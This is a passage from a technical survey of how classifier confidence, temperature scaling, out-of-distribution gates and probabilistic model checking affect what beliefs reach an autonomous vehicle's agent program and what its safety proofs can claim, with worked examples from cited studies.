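| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error but almost none of the gap. The ensemble reduced both. Its five networks tend to disagree on difficult images, and averaging their scores lowers the confidence on those images. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces doubtful training labels with a running average of the network's own predictions, and adds an output for abstaining. It improved the ranking only slightly.

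Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test of whether a network's ranking could be better. They train a small extra network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether the classifier is wrong. If this predictor does better than the classifier's own confidence, the features contain information missing from the confidence. On CIFAR-100, the predictor did better than raw and temperature-scaled confidence, but hardly better than the ensemble's confidence.

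Like selective risk, these figures count every error equally, and Rabanser and Papernot leave unequal losses to future work.

### Classifiers with a broken ranking

Some networks benefit much more from a change of temperature. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and scored their ranking on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is no better than chance. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network with an unusually poor ranking, ordinary temperature scaling lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.35. Choosing the temperature for the best ranking instead of the best probabilities lowered it to 0.20. Neither method helped VGG16, an older and less accurate network.

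The best method in Cattelan and Silva's comparison shifts each image's logits to average zero, divides them by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest one as the score. It considerably improved how 58 of the 84 networks ranked their predictions. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage with its raw scores, but after tuning it did so at 55% coverage. Cattelan and Silva suspect that underconfidence caused the poor rankings, because overconfident networks usually ranked their predictions well.

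Their results show that the effect of a temperature depends on the network, but they don't refute Rabanser and Papernot, who tested fewer networks. The results also show that good probabilities and good rankings are separate aims. The methods that improved ranking most did little for calibration and sometimes worsened it, and the largest adjusted logit is not a probability. An engineer who wants both could rank images with the tuned score and then use isotonic regression to turn that score into a probability.

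Neither approach removes the effect of distribution shift. In Rabanser's thesis, the gap on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 under the strongest distortions, and it also widened on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Cattelan and Silva's tuning still helped on moderately distorted ImageNet photographs. By abstaining on the rest, a ResNet could restore its original accuracy of 81% while classifying 59% of the images, compared with 52% before tuning. But these percentages assume a threshold chosen for the distorted images, which a vehicle entering fog does not have.

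### Recalibrating when labels are scarce or late

A temperature fitted to held-out images from last summer may not suit the images a vehicle sees now. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a classifier of handwritten and photographed digits had a calibration error of 1.5% on the kind of images used to calibrate it and 16% on digits from another collection. An engineer may therefore want to recalibrate while the vehicle is in use, which requires knowing what was actually on the road.

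A vehicle that believes `clear` drives on and finds out within seconds whether the classifier was right, but one that stops or turns away may never find out. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that late labels do not invalidate one kind of monitoring guarantee, provided that the delay is independent of the outcome. On the road, the delay often depends on the outcome, because the vehicle stays away from objects that might be obstacles.

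Filling in the missing labels from the network's own scores only hides its overconfidence. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that labels filled in this way are harmless on average if they are calibrated and if, for a given input and score, whether the true label arrives does not depend on what it is. This network is overconfident, so 1,000 images that score 0.002 would count as two obstacles instead of 43, and the network would appear to need no correction.

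Some methods for recalibrating during use can handle delayed answers. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) studies the basic setting, in which the system must give each probability before it sees the answer. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) proves that calibration across many groups of inputs is possible even when answers arrive after unknown and varying delays, as when a doctor must treat new patients before learning how earlier ones fared. These guarantees concern long-run averages, so they do not limit the error on the next image, and they require the answers to arrive eventually.

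Without labels, the engineer has to assume something about the change. *CyberCane* (2026) tested a simple method on phishing detectors. The method assumes that the scores of incoming mail form two overlapping groups, treats the lower group as legitimate mail, and sets the threshold so that 1% of that group would raise a false alarm. This largely repaired the thresholds of conventional detectors on older collections of email, but on a newer one their false-alarm rate was still 5% to 10% after recalibration from two of the sources. On the road, the same method would group a low-scoring mattress with the empty roads.

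*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains why the engineer needs labelled examples from the new conditions to certify new thresholds, unless the kind of change is known. Unlabelled images can reveal that the inputs have changed, but without that knowledge they cannot be used to certify the thresholds.

Checking a correction takes many more labels than fitting it. Cattelan and Silva needed fewer than 500 labelled images to tune their best method on ImageNet. The earlier test of the `clear` threshold requires 1,497 `clear` beliefs without an error. If the recalibrated layer asserts `clear` on one image in ten, collecting that many beliefs takes about 15,000 labelled images.

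### What happens to the proof

Recalibration does not change the agent program, so every property that AJPF proved for all possible sequences of beliefs still holds. For example, the agent still tries to stop whenever it believes `obstacle`. With an unstructured environment, the model checker has already explored the runs in which the perception layer abstains on every image.

The step from belief to fact is affected. The original argument assumed that the agent believes `obstacle` whenever there is one. Recalibrating an overconfident network makes this assumption false more often, because real obstacles with raw scores between 0.8 and 0.941 no longer produce the belief. The agent with four plans allows a different argument, if it always acts on its current beliefs:

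1. Proved of the agent: □( A(car, follow_path) ⇒ B(car, clear) )
2. Assumed of perception: □( obstacle ⇒ ¬B(car, clear) )
3. Therefore: □( obstacle ⇒ ¬A(car, follow_path) )

The assumption in line 2 now allows the perception layer to abstain over an obstacle and forbids only a false `clear`. Recalibration makes violations rarer, but a single obstacle with a raw score below 0.000004 still breaks the assumption.

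Proofs of progress are more fragile. Suppose an engineer proved that the vehicle always eventually follows the path or stops, assuming that the perception layer always eventually asserts `clear` or `obstacle`. Before recalibration, an image with a raw score of 0.001 produced `clear`, which satisfied this assumption. After recalibration, the same score gives a 3.1% chance of an obstacle, which is too high for `clear` even at walking pace. The vehicle slows and looks again, but it can remain undecided indefinitely. The agent still follows its plans, but the proof doesn't cover a run where this happens because the assumption is false.

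An engineer who built a structured environment from recorded beliefs has the same problem. If the old perception layer never abstained on more than three images in a row, the environment may leave out longer runs of abstentions, which the new temperature can make common. The engineer then has to revise the environment and run AJPF again.

If the temperature rises from 1 to 2 during a drive, while the car approaches a scene with a raw score of 0.001, the belief `clear` disappears although nothing on the road has changed. A structured environment in which `clear` ends only when something appears on the road does not include this event. Engineers can avoid this problem by changing the temperature only while the car is parked, after checking the new beliefs against the proof's assumptions.

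## What does an out-of-distribution gate change in the agent's beliefs?

An out-of-distribution gate scores how closely an image resembles the network's training data. If the score is too low, the perception layer withholds or marks the belief, even if the network's confidence is high. A confidence threshold alone may let through a false belief about a mattress if the training data contained no mattresses, because the network's confidence can be as high for an unfamiliar object as for a familiar one.

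### Four scores for familiarity

The simplest score is the network's largest softmax value, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed as a baseline. The paper judged it by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. AUROC is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but the AUROC was still 90% because most real digits scored even higher.

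Softmax ignores the overall size of the logits. The energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use instead, depends on it:

E(x) = −T × ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zⱼ is the logit of class j, and T is a temperature, set to 1 below. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the gate uses −E as its score. The table compares the two scores for the earlier images.

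| Image | Logits | Largest softmax value | −E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.77 | 3.27 |
| First image with 7 subtracted from each logit | −4.0, −5.5, −6.5 | 0.77 | −3.73 |
| Dark image | 1.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 0.82 | 3.20 |

Only the energy distinguishes the first two rows. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, while −E was 11.19 and 7.11. But Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's logits change linearly as an input moves far from the training data. If the largest logit grows, so does −E, and the gate wrongly treats the input as more familiar the farther away it is.

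Other gates measure distance between features, the numbers that the network's second-to-last layer passes to the layer that computes the logits. The Mahalanobis distance runs from an image's features to the nearest class average, and gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. It works best if each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution, which Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found was not the case. Their own gate avoids this assumption by storing the features of the training images and measuring the distance to the k-th nearest:

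rₖ(x) = ‖φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here φ(x) is the list of features for image x, and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored list, also scaled to length one. The CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 50.

### Setting the gate's threshold

Liu et al. and Sun et al. both set the gate's threshold using only familiar images. An engineer could score held-out images from ordinary drives and choose the threshold that 95% of them pass. The gate would then stop about 5% of ordinary images, but how many unfamiliar images it stops would depend on what the vehicle encounters.

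Sun and colleagues tested gates set this way on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using five collections of unfamiliar photographs. The table shows the share of these photographs that passed.

| Score | Average | Best collection | Worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 58% | 45% | 66% |
| Energy | 38% | 10% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38% | 6% | 84% |
| Nearest neighbours | 29% | 19% | 48% |

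The Mahalanobis gate stopped nearly everything in one collection and almost nothing in another, so a good result on one kind of unfamiliar object is weak evidence of how the gate will perform on another kind.

The held-out images have to come from different drives than the stored ones, as in a calibration test. Otherwise they would be very close to the stored images, the threshold would be too strict, and the gate would stop far more than 5% of ordinary images on a new road.

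### Unfamiliar images and misread images

The network can read an unfamiliar image correctly and misread a familiar one. Fog makes every image look different, but the network may still recognise a truck. In the dark image, the network mistakes a real obstacle for a shadow, yet the energy score is almost the same as the first image's.

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | The belief should pass. | The gate has no reason to stop the belief. Only the confidence threshold might. |
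| **Unfamiliar image** | A gate that works withholds a true belief. | A gate that works withholds a false belief. |

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) criticises researchers for testing gates only on whether they recognise unfamiliar inputs, when the gates' stated purpose is usually to catch a classifier's mistakes. A gate can do well on such a test even if it lets through every familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

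They therefore measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all levels of coverage. Any accepted image of a new class counts as an error. The table gives some of their results for a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Largest softmax value | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Distorted, for example by blur | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen kinds of a known class | 7.0% | 15.8% |
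| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better only on some new classes. It can miss ordinary mistakes because a misclassified image may lie close to the average of the wrong class. Across the study, softmax scores were best or close to best on everything except new classes.

Softmax scores need enough decimal places to rank right predictions above wrong ones reliably. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, rounding affected 82% of a Vision Transformer's scores on CIFAR-10 and lowered the probability that a right prediction outscored a wrong one from 95% to 86%. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit arithmetic or applying a temperature first.

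### Deleting, replacing or marking the belief

When the gate stops an image, the perception layer can delete the belief, replace it with `obstacle_unknown`, or keep it and add a second belief, `unfamiliar`. The second belief has an effect only if a plan tests it:

```
+!drive : { B obstacle }         <- stop;
+!drive : { B unfamiliar }       <- slow, look_again;
+!drive : { B obstacle_unknown } <- slow, look_again;
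+!drive : { B clear, B path }    <- follow_path;
+!drive : { B clear }            <- stop;
```

The table shows what the agent receives and does under each design, assuming that the agent believes `path` and that `path` comes from a map. The gate therefore does not affect `path`.

| Obstacle score | Gate | Delete | Replace | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | passes | `obstacle`: stop | `obstacle`: stop | `obstacle`: stop |
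| 0.8 or more | stops | nothing: no plan applies | `obstacle_unknown`: slow, look again | `obstacle`, `unfamiliar`: stop |
| 0.002 to 0.8 | passes | `obstacle_unknown`: slow, look again | `obstacle_unknown`: slow, look again | `obstacle_unknown`: slow, look again |
| 0.002 to 0.8 | stops | nothing: no plan applies | `obstacle_unknown`: slow, look again | `obstacle_unknown`, `unfamiliar`: slow, look again |
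| 0.002 or less | passes | `clear`: follow the path | `clear`: follow the path | `clear`: follow the path |
| 0.002 or less | stops | nothing: no plan applies | `obstacle_unknown`: slow, look again | `clear`, `unfamiliar`: slow, look again |

Deleting the belief is the most dangerous design, because a vehicle with no applicable plan may keep following the path. The result is worse for the simplified agent with two plans. If the network scores a mattress at 0.95, this agent would stop if it had no gate, but the gate deletes its belief `obstacle`, so it drives into the mattress.

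Replacing the belief fits the view of Sun and colleagues that a reliable classifier should label unfamiliar inputs "unknown". This change requires no new plan, but it weakens the response to a probable obstacle, since the vehicle now slows for the mattress instead of stopping. The agent also can't tell an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. A closer look may clarify an ambiguous image, but an object the network never learned may stay unrecognisable at any distance, and then asking a person is more useful.

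Marking keeps both pieces of information. Santillana reaches a similar conclusion about unseen network attacks and recommends reporting the attack score and the abstention as a pair, not as one number. But the order of the plans matters again. If the programmer puts the `unfamiliar` plan below the path-following plan, the vehicle follows the path whenever it believes `clear` and `path`, marked or not. AJPF can find this mistake by checking

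□( A(car, follow_path) ⇒ ¬B(car, unfamiliar) )

The `unfamiliar` mark works on the road only if the perception layer delivers it in the same update as `clear`. If `clear` arrives first, the agent may set off before it learns that the image was unfamiliar.

Marking also weakens what the proof has to assume about perception. Previously, the agent must never believe `clear` when there is an obstacle. Now it may, as long as it also believes `unfamiliar`:

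□( obstacle ⇒ ( ¬B(car, clear) ∨ B(car, unfamiliar) ) )

An obstacle that the network scores as clear and the gate passes still makes this assumption false.

### What the gate does to 10,000 frames

Suppose 1% of 10,000 camera frames are unfamiliar, and the gate passes 95% of ordinary frames and stops 70% of unfamiliar ones, which is about the average for the nearest-neighbour gate in the CIFAR-10 test.

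| | Gate passes | Gate stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar frames | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All frames | 9,435 | 565 | 10,000 |

With the replacing design, the perception layer withholds 565 beliefs, and only 70 of them (about one in eight) concern unfamiliar frames. If only 0.1% of frames were unfamiliar, the share would be about one in 72. An agent that receives `unfamiliar` should therefore not conclude that the object ahead is probably new.

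The gate can still reduce the total loss. At the earlier losses of 0.2 per abstention and 100 per missed obstacle, 565 abstentions add 113. If half of the unfamiliar frames would otherwise have led to a missed obstacle, the gate prevents 35 misses, avoiding a loss of 3,500, and leaves 15, with a loss of 1,500. If ordinary frames would otherwise have caused no loss, the gate reduces the total loss as long as more than about 1.6% of unfamiliar frames would have led to a miss without it.

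These figures treat every frame as a separate decision. At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames take about 17 minutes, so the gate stops a frame every 1.8 seconds on average. A vehicle that slowed each time would make very little progress. The engineer could lower the threshold so that 99% of ordinary frames pass, which would reduce the needless abstentions from 495 to 99. But more than 30 unfamiliar frames would probably get through, and only a test on unfamiliar images can show how many.

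### Inputs close to the training data

Gates do worst on inputs that resemble the training data but don't belong to any known class. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 scores on ImageNet classifiers, using two sets of such "near" images and three sets of more distant ones. The table gives the AUROC of four of these scores on two networks, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and a ResNet.

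| Score | ViT, near | ViT, far | ResNet, near | ResNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 73.5% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 62.4% | 79.0% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.0% | 92.7% | 55.4% | 74.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.9% | 90.7% | 68.6% | 90.3% |

All four scores were worse on near images. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four on the ViT and the worst on the ResNet, so an engineer has to test a gate with the network the vehicle will use.

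Shin and Kim attribute the difference to distant images failing to activate many of the features typical of their predicted class, which near images activate much as real members of the class do. They therefore added a second score that measures how unusual an image is along only the 16 feature directions most active for its predicted class. Adding it at half weight improved the near AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 scores and seven networks. But on the three networks they studied most closely, no combination exceeded 82%.

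Other recent detectors report somewhat higher figures on different tests:

- *DUO* (2026), which uses a diffusion model, averaged 83.5% on near pairs of small-photograph collections. The next best method had 79.4%.
- *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a vision-language model and reached 84.2% on a near collection, compared with 96.7% on photographs of textures.
- *ClusterMine* (2025) compares six detectors on another near collection, where they ranged from 79.7% to 86.0%.

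Some of these tests are unreliable. *ClusterMine* reports that about 60% of Places, a popular set of supposedly unfamiliar scenes, overlaps in meaning with the training classes. The detector that ranked first on Places came last on a hand-picked set with almost no overlap.

A flawed test can also make a good gate look useless. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a gate with an AUROC of 32.6% on a class of documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class was in the training data, and when the researchers left it out, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. To test the vehicle's gate on mattresses, an engineer should remove mattresses from both the network's training images and the images used to fit the gate.

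### A gate that rejected almost nothing

*Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier whose mistakes have little to do with how unfamiliar its input is. The classifier predicts whether leukaemia patients have a certain mutation, using flow cytometry data that measures thousands of individual cells from each patient's bone marrow.

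The classifier learned from 172 patients treated at a hospital in Bordeaux in 2019 and 2020. Legrand and colleagues tested it on two other groups. One had 156 patients from 2013 to 2018, measured with the same protocol. The other had 242 patients, measured with a different protocol and different fluorescent dyes.

Their gate measures how far the distribution of each patient's cells is from that of the training data. Unlike the gates above, it used labelled examples from the test groups to set its threshold. They chose the threshold that best separated right predictions from wrong ones on a fifth of the test patients, and evaluated it on the rest.

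| Test group | Accuracy before the gate | Right predictions kept | Wrong predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | 84% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Different dyes | 79% | about 60% | about 20% |

The gate removed most of the mistakes when the dyes differed, but it also withheld about 40% of the right predictions. It rejected almost no patients from the earlier years, although the classifier was wrong about 16% of them. These patients' data lay close to the training data, so the gate correctly classed them as familiar, and the errors had a cause other than unfamiliar data.

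This difference is not visible when the two groups are combined. The gate rejected 30.9% of all patients, and the error rate was 33% among those rejected and 13% among the rest. An engineer who saw only these numbers might expect the gate to help in both situations. The study covers one task at one hospital, but the vehicle could have the same problem on a familiar road where the network often mistakes branches for shadows.

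### Requiring both checks

Legrand and colleagues conclude that a gate should be part of a larger system that also uses the classifier's confidence. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) makes the same distinction between familiar but difficult inputs and unfamiliar ones, and lets the user set how much each kind matters. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) treats them as one problem, in which the system should reject any input it would misclassify, whatever the cause.

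According to *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), an ordinary out-of-distribution gate is meant to separate unfamiliar inputs from all familiar ones, including those the classifier gets wrong. A combined system needs a score that separates correct predictions from both misclassified familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs.

The simplest combination asserts `clear` only if the obstacle score is at most 0.002 and the gate passes the image. Adding the gate can't increase the number of false `clear` beliefs, because it only removes beliefs. But it can increase their share if it removes mostly true ones.

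The gate helps less if it fails on the same images as the network. Suppose that all 100 unfamiliar frames show mattresses, the network scores 20 of them low enough for `clear`, and the gate passes 30.

| Relation between the two failures | False `clear` beliefs |
|---|---|
| Never on the same frame | 0 |
| Independent | 6 |
| Together as often as possible | 20 |

In the last case, the gate prevents none of the false beliefs, although it stops 70% of the mattresses.

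Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a reason to expect such shared failures. A network computes its logits from its features, so if a mattress produces the same features as an empty road, it also produces the same logits. The softmax value, the energy and both distance scores are then the same as for an empty road. Nothing in training pushes the network to learn a feature that distinguishes the two if no training image requires it.

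They demonstrated this with a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The features it computed for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Their second experiment tested whether a better distance measure could solve the problem. They took four ImageNet networks and trained a simple classifier to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones, using examples of both, which a real gate would not have. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the hardest collection. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others. An engineer who does not know what the vehicle will encounter therefore cannot choose the best directions in advance.

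Li and colleagues argue that no score based on such a network can solve this, and that combining scores does not either. If the aim is only to reduce errors, the benchmarks do not support so strong a claim, since Shin and Kim improved every score they tested by adding another. But that improvement is an average, so it is little evidence about the particular objects on which all the scores fail.

A gate that does not depend on the network's confidence can fail on the same inputs as one that does. Santillana also tested a detector that measures the Mahalanobis distance from normal network traffic. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, where no confidence threshold worked for VX-One, this detector's AUROC was at most 57% for every attack family left out of training. If neither check distinguishes a mattress from empty road, the vehicle needs other evidence, such as a lidar measurement of the mattress's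 height.

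## How can the error rates of beliefs enter the proof?

The proof that the vehicle does not drive past an obstacle assumes that the agent never believes `clear` when an obstacle is there. No network can promise this, but an engineer can measure how often the perception layer gets it wrong and put the measured rate into the argument:

1. Proved of the agent: □( A(car, follow_path) ⇒ B(car, clear) )
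2. Measured of perception: when there is an obstacle, the agent believes `clear` at most 2% of the time.
3. Therefore: when there is an obstacle, the agent follows the path at most 2% of the time.

Line 3 covers one look at one obstacle, but a drive contains many looks, and each belief affects where the vehicle will be at the next one. Researchers therefore turn the error rates into a Markov chain, a model of a system that moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. AJPF tests whether a property holds in every run of the agent, while a probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, computes the probability that a run of the chain ends badly.

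### A pedestrian on the pavement

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a car on a road of 65 cells. The pavement beside cell 57 holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car has to stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop earlier. At each step a classifier labels what is on the pavement, and the controller treats the label as true. One of their confusion matrices gives these probabilities:

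| On the pavement | Label "pedestrian" | Label "object" | Label "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The matrix becomes a Markov chain as follows:

1. Fix what is really on the pavement, which selects one row.
2. Take one state of the car, meaning its position and speed.
3. For each label in the row, work out which state the controller would move the car to.
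4. Add the label's probability to that move. If two labels lead to the same move, their probabilities add up.
5. Repeat for every state.

The model checker then assigns each state s a number x(s), the probability of eventually reaching the bad outcome from there. It is 1 in the bad state and 0 in states from which the bad outcome is out of reach. For all other states,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × x(s′)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. This gives one equation per state, and the model checker solves them together.

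The probability of stopping can be worked out by hand when there is a pedestrian and the car starts in the first cell at speed 10. The car can lose one unit of speed per step. Slowing down at each of ten steps takes it 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, exactly to cell 56, so it has to slow down at every step. The label "object" also makes the car slow down, so either "pedestrian" or "object" is enough in the first nine steps, but the last step requires "pedestrian". The classifier labels a pedestrian "pedestrian" in 10 of 15 images and either "pedestrian" or "object" in 12 of 15, so the probability of stopping is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.)

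The calculation treats the ten labels as independent. If the classifier repeated its first label all ten times, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time. Repeated errors made voting over several frames less reliable. Here, though, assuming independence is pessimistic, because the car needs ten usable labels in a row.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, the share of pedestrians it recognises, and its precision, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are right. When recall rose and precision fell, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also to stop unnecessarily. Maximising either measure could not satisfy all the requirements.

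### An aircraft that follows a centre line

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, apply the same idea to a real network. TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, it estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. The researchers divided the position into five ranges and the heading into three, and compared the network's estimates with the truth on 11,108 images. For the heading, they counted:

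| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row's total gives the transition probabilities. When the aircraft is heading straight, for example, the network outputs "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. These numbers replace both the camera and the network, so the model's size doesn't depend on the network's size.

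The model checker has to compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway, which means straying more than 8 metres from the centre line, and the probability that it ever turns more than 35 degrees away from that line. In PRISM's notation, the first is `P=?[F(cte = −1)]`, where `F` means "eventually", `cte` is the distance from the centre line, and −1 marks the error state.

The published code lets a reader trace the shortest route to a heading error. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, so the right action is to do nothing.

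1. The network reads the position as central with probability 0.842, left with 0.010 and right with 0.148. Combined with the heading probabilities above, this makes the controller go straight 61% of the time, turn right 27% of the time and turn left 12% of the time.
2. After a needless right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and heading right. The controller should now turn left, but with probability 0.037 it misjudges the situation and turns right again, which takes the aircraft past 35 degrees.
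3. The probability of both mistakes is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The route through two left turns adds almost nothing, because the network rarely misreads a left heading.

PRISM does this for all routes at once and needed less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

### A guard that rejects doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard. They used 5,554 other images to search for patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One of these patterns occurred in 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. The guard rejects an image that shows such a pattern, and the system takes another. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed.

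| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position read correctly | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading read correctly | 69.99% | 76% |
| Turned more than 35 degrees after two moves | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Off the taxiway after three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |

The last two rows follow from the published transition probabilities and cover two and three moves respectively, the fewest in which each error can occur. Both risks fell by more than half, although accuracy rose by only a few percentage points, because the guard happened to remove many of the confusions that most affect the controller. For instance, the share of right headings that the network classified as left fell from 10.7% to 4.8%.

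The guard also rejects good readings. The network had read the heading correctly in 840 of the 1,983 rejected images.

### Unchanging inputs and independent retries

The analysis assumes no distribution shift. The matrix averages over the light and weather in the test set, so all its entries can be wrong in other conditions.

The model of the guard also assumes that every image has a 17.9% chance of failing, whether or not the previous image failed. But if a low sun causes one failure, it will probably cause the next, and the system aborts after ten failures in a row. The table compares independent failures with failures that repeat in the next image with probability 0.8, the figure used earlier for false alarms.

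| Failures in a row | Independent | Each repeats with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 10 | about 1 in 30 million | 2.4% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude from the very small probability of aborting that the fail-safe mechanism works well. That conclusion depends on independence. Retrying also has no penalty in their model because the aircraft does not move while the camera tries again, whereas a vehicle on the road would keep moving.

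The failure rate also varies with the true heading. About 95% of the images with a left heading passed the guard, but only 79% of those with a straight heading did. The model uses 82.1% for all headings. The researchers mention that it would be more precise to use a separate rate for each state and to drop their simplifying assumption that errors in position and heading are independent.

### Error rates that are themselves uncertain

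Even if nothing changes, 11,108 images give only estimates of the true error rates. None of the 2,101 left headings was read as right, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. But by the binomial bound used earlier for thresholds, the true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, which was much slower. Within two hours, the software could handle only the shortest horizons, and they had to leave out the transitions that never occurred in the data. In a smaller case where they could include those transitions, the interval hardly changed.

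In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out a second source of error. A Markov chain divides distance into cells and uses one error rate per cell, but a detector's accuracy changes continuously with distance. Suppose a detector misses 5% of obstacles at the near end of a cell and 15% at the far end. The average is 10%, but a car that always takes its picture at the far end has a miss rate of 15%, so the model overestimates its safety.

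To address this, they replace each probability with an interval wide enough to cover both the sampling error and the variation within the cell. The model checker then assumes the worst value in each interval. They proved that, with high probability, the result does not overstate the system's safety. In tests of automatic braking, including one with a YOLO11 detector in a driving simulator, their estimates did not overstate safety, while those of simpler methods did.

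### A column for "unknown"

The matrices so far have no room for abstention, because the classifier always names a class. For the vehicle, the columns should be the beliefs that reach the agent, including `obstacle_unknown`. Suppose an engineer measures the following rates, then lowers the threshold for `clear` and measures again:

| | `obstacle` | `obstacle_unknown` | `clear` |
|---|---|---|---|
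| Obstacle, old threshold | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Obstacle, lower threshold | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| No obstacle, old threshold | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| No obstacle, lower threshold | 1% | 44% | 55% |

If the vehicle wrongly believes there is no obstacle in 2% of its encounters with one, the probability of at least one such error in 100 independent encounters is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. At an error rate of 0.5%, it is 39%.

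These figures count only the first look. The agent with the plan "slow, look again" gets another image after each abstention, and that image may produce a false `clear` too. If x is the probability that the agent ends up denying the obstacle, the equation for the old threshold is

x = 0.02 + 0.08x

which gives x = 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold, assuming that every look is independent.

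| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Denies an obstacle at the first look | 2% | 0.5% |
| At least one such denial in 100 encounters | 87% | 39% |
| Denies an obstacle sooner or later | 2.2% | 0.55% |
| At least one such denial in 100 encounters | 89% | 43% |
| Average number of looks on a free road | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The result depends on the agent program as much as on the matrix. The simplified agent with two plans tests only `obstacle`, so the last two columns are equivalent for it. With either threshold, it drives on in 10% of encounters, and over 100 encounters it is almost certain to do so at least once.

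Encounters may not be independent either, since several obstacles may lie in the same fog. Even so, the chance of at least one denial at the first look in 100 encounters is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 50% if the rate is 0.5%. At a rate of 2%, the sum is 200%, so it sets no limit.

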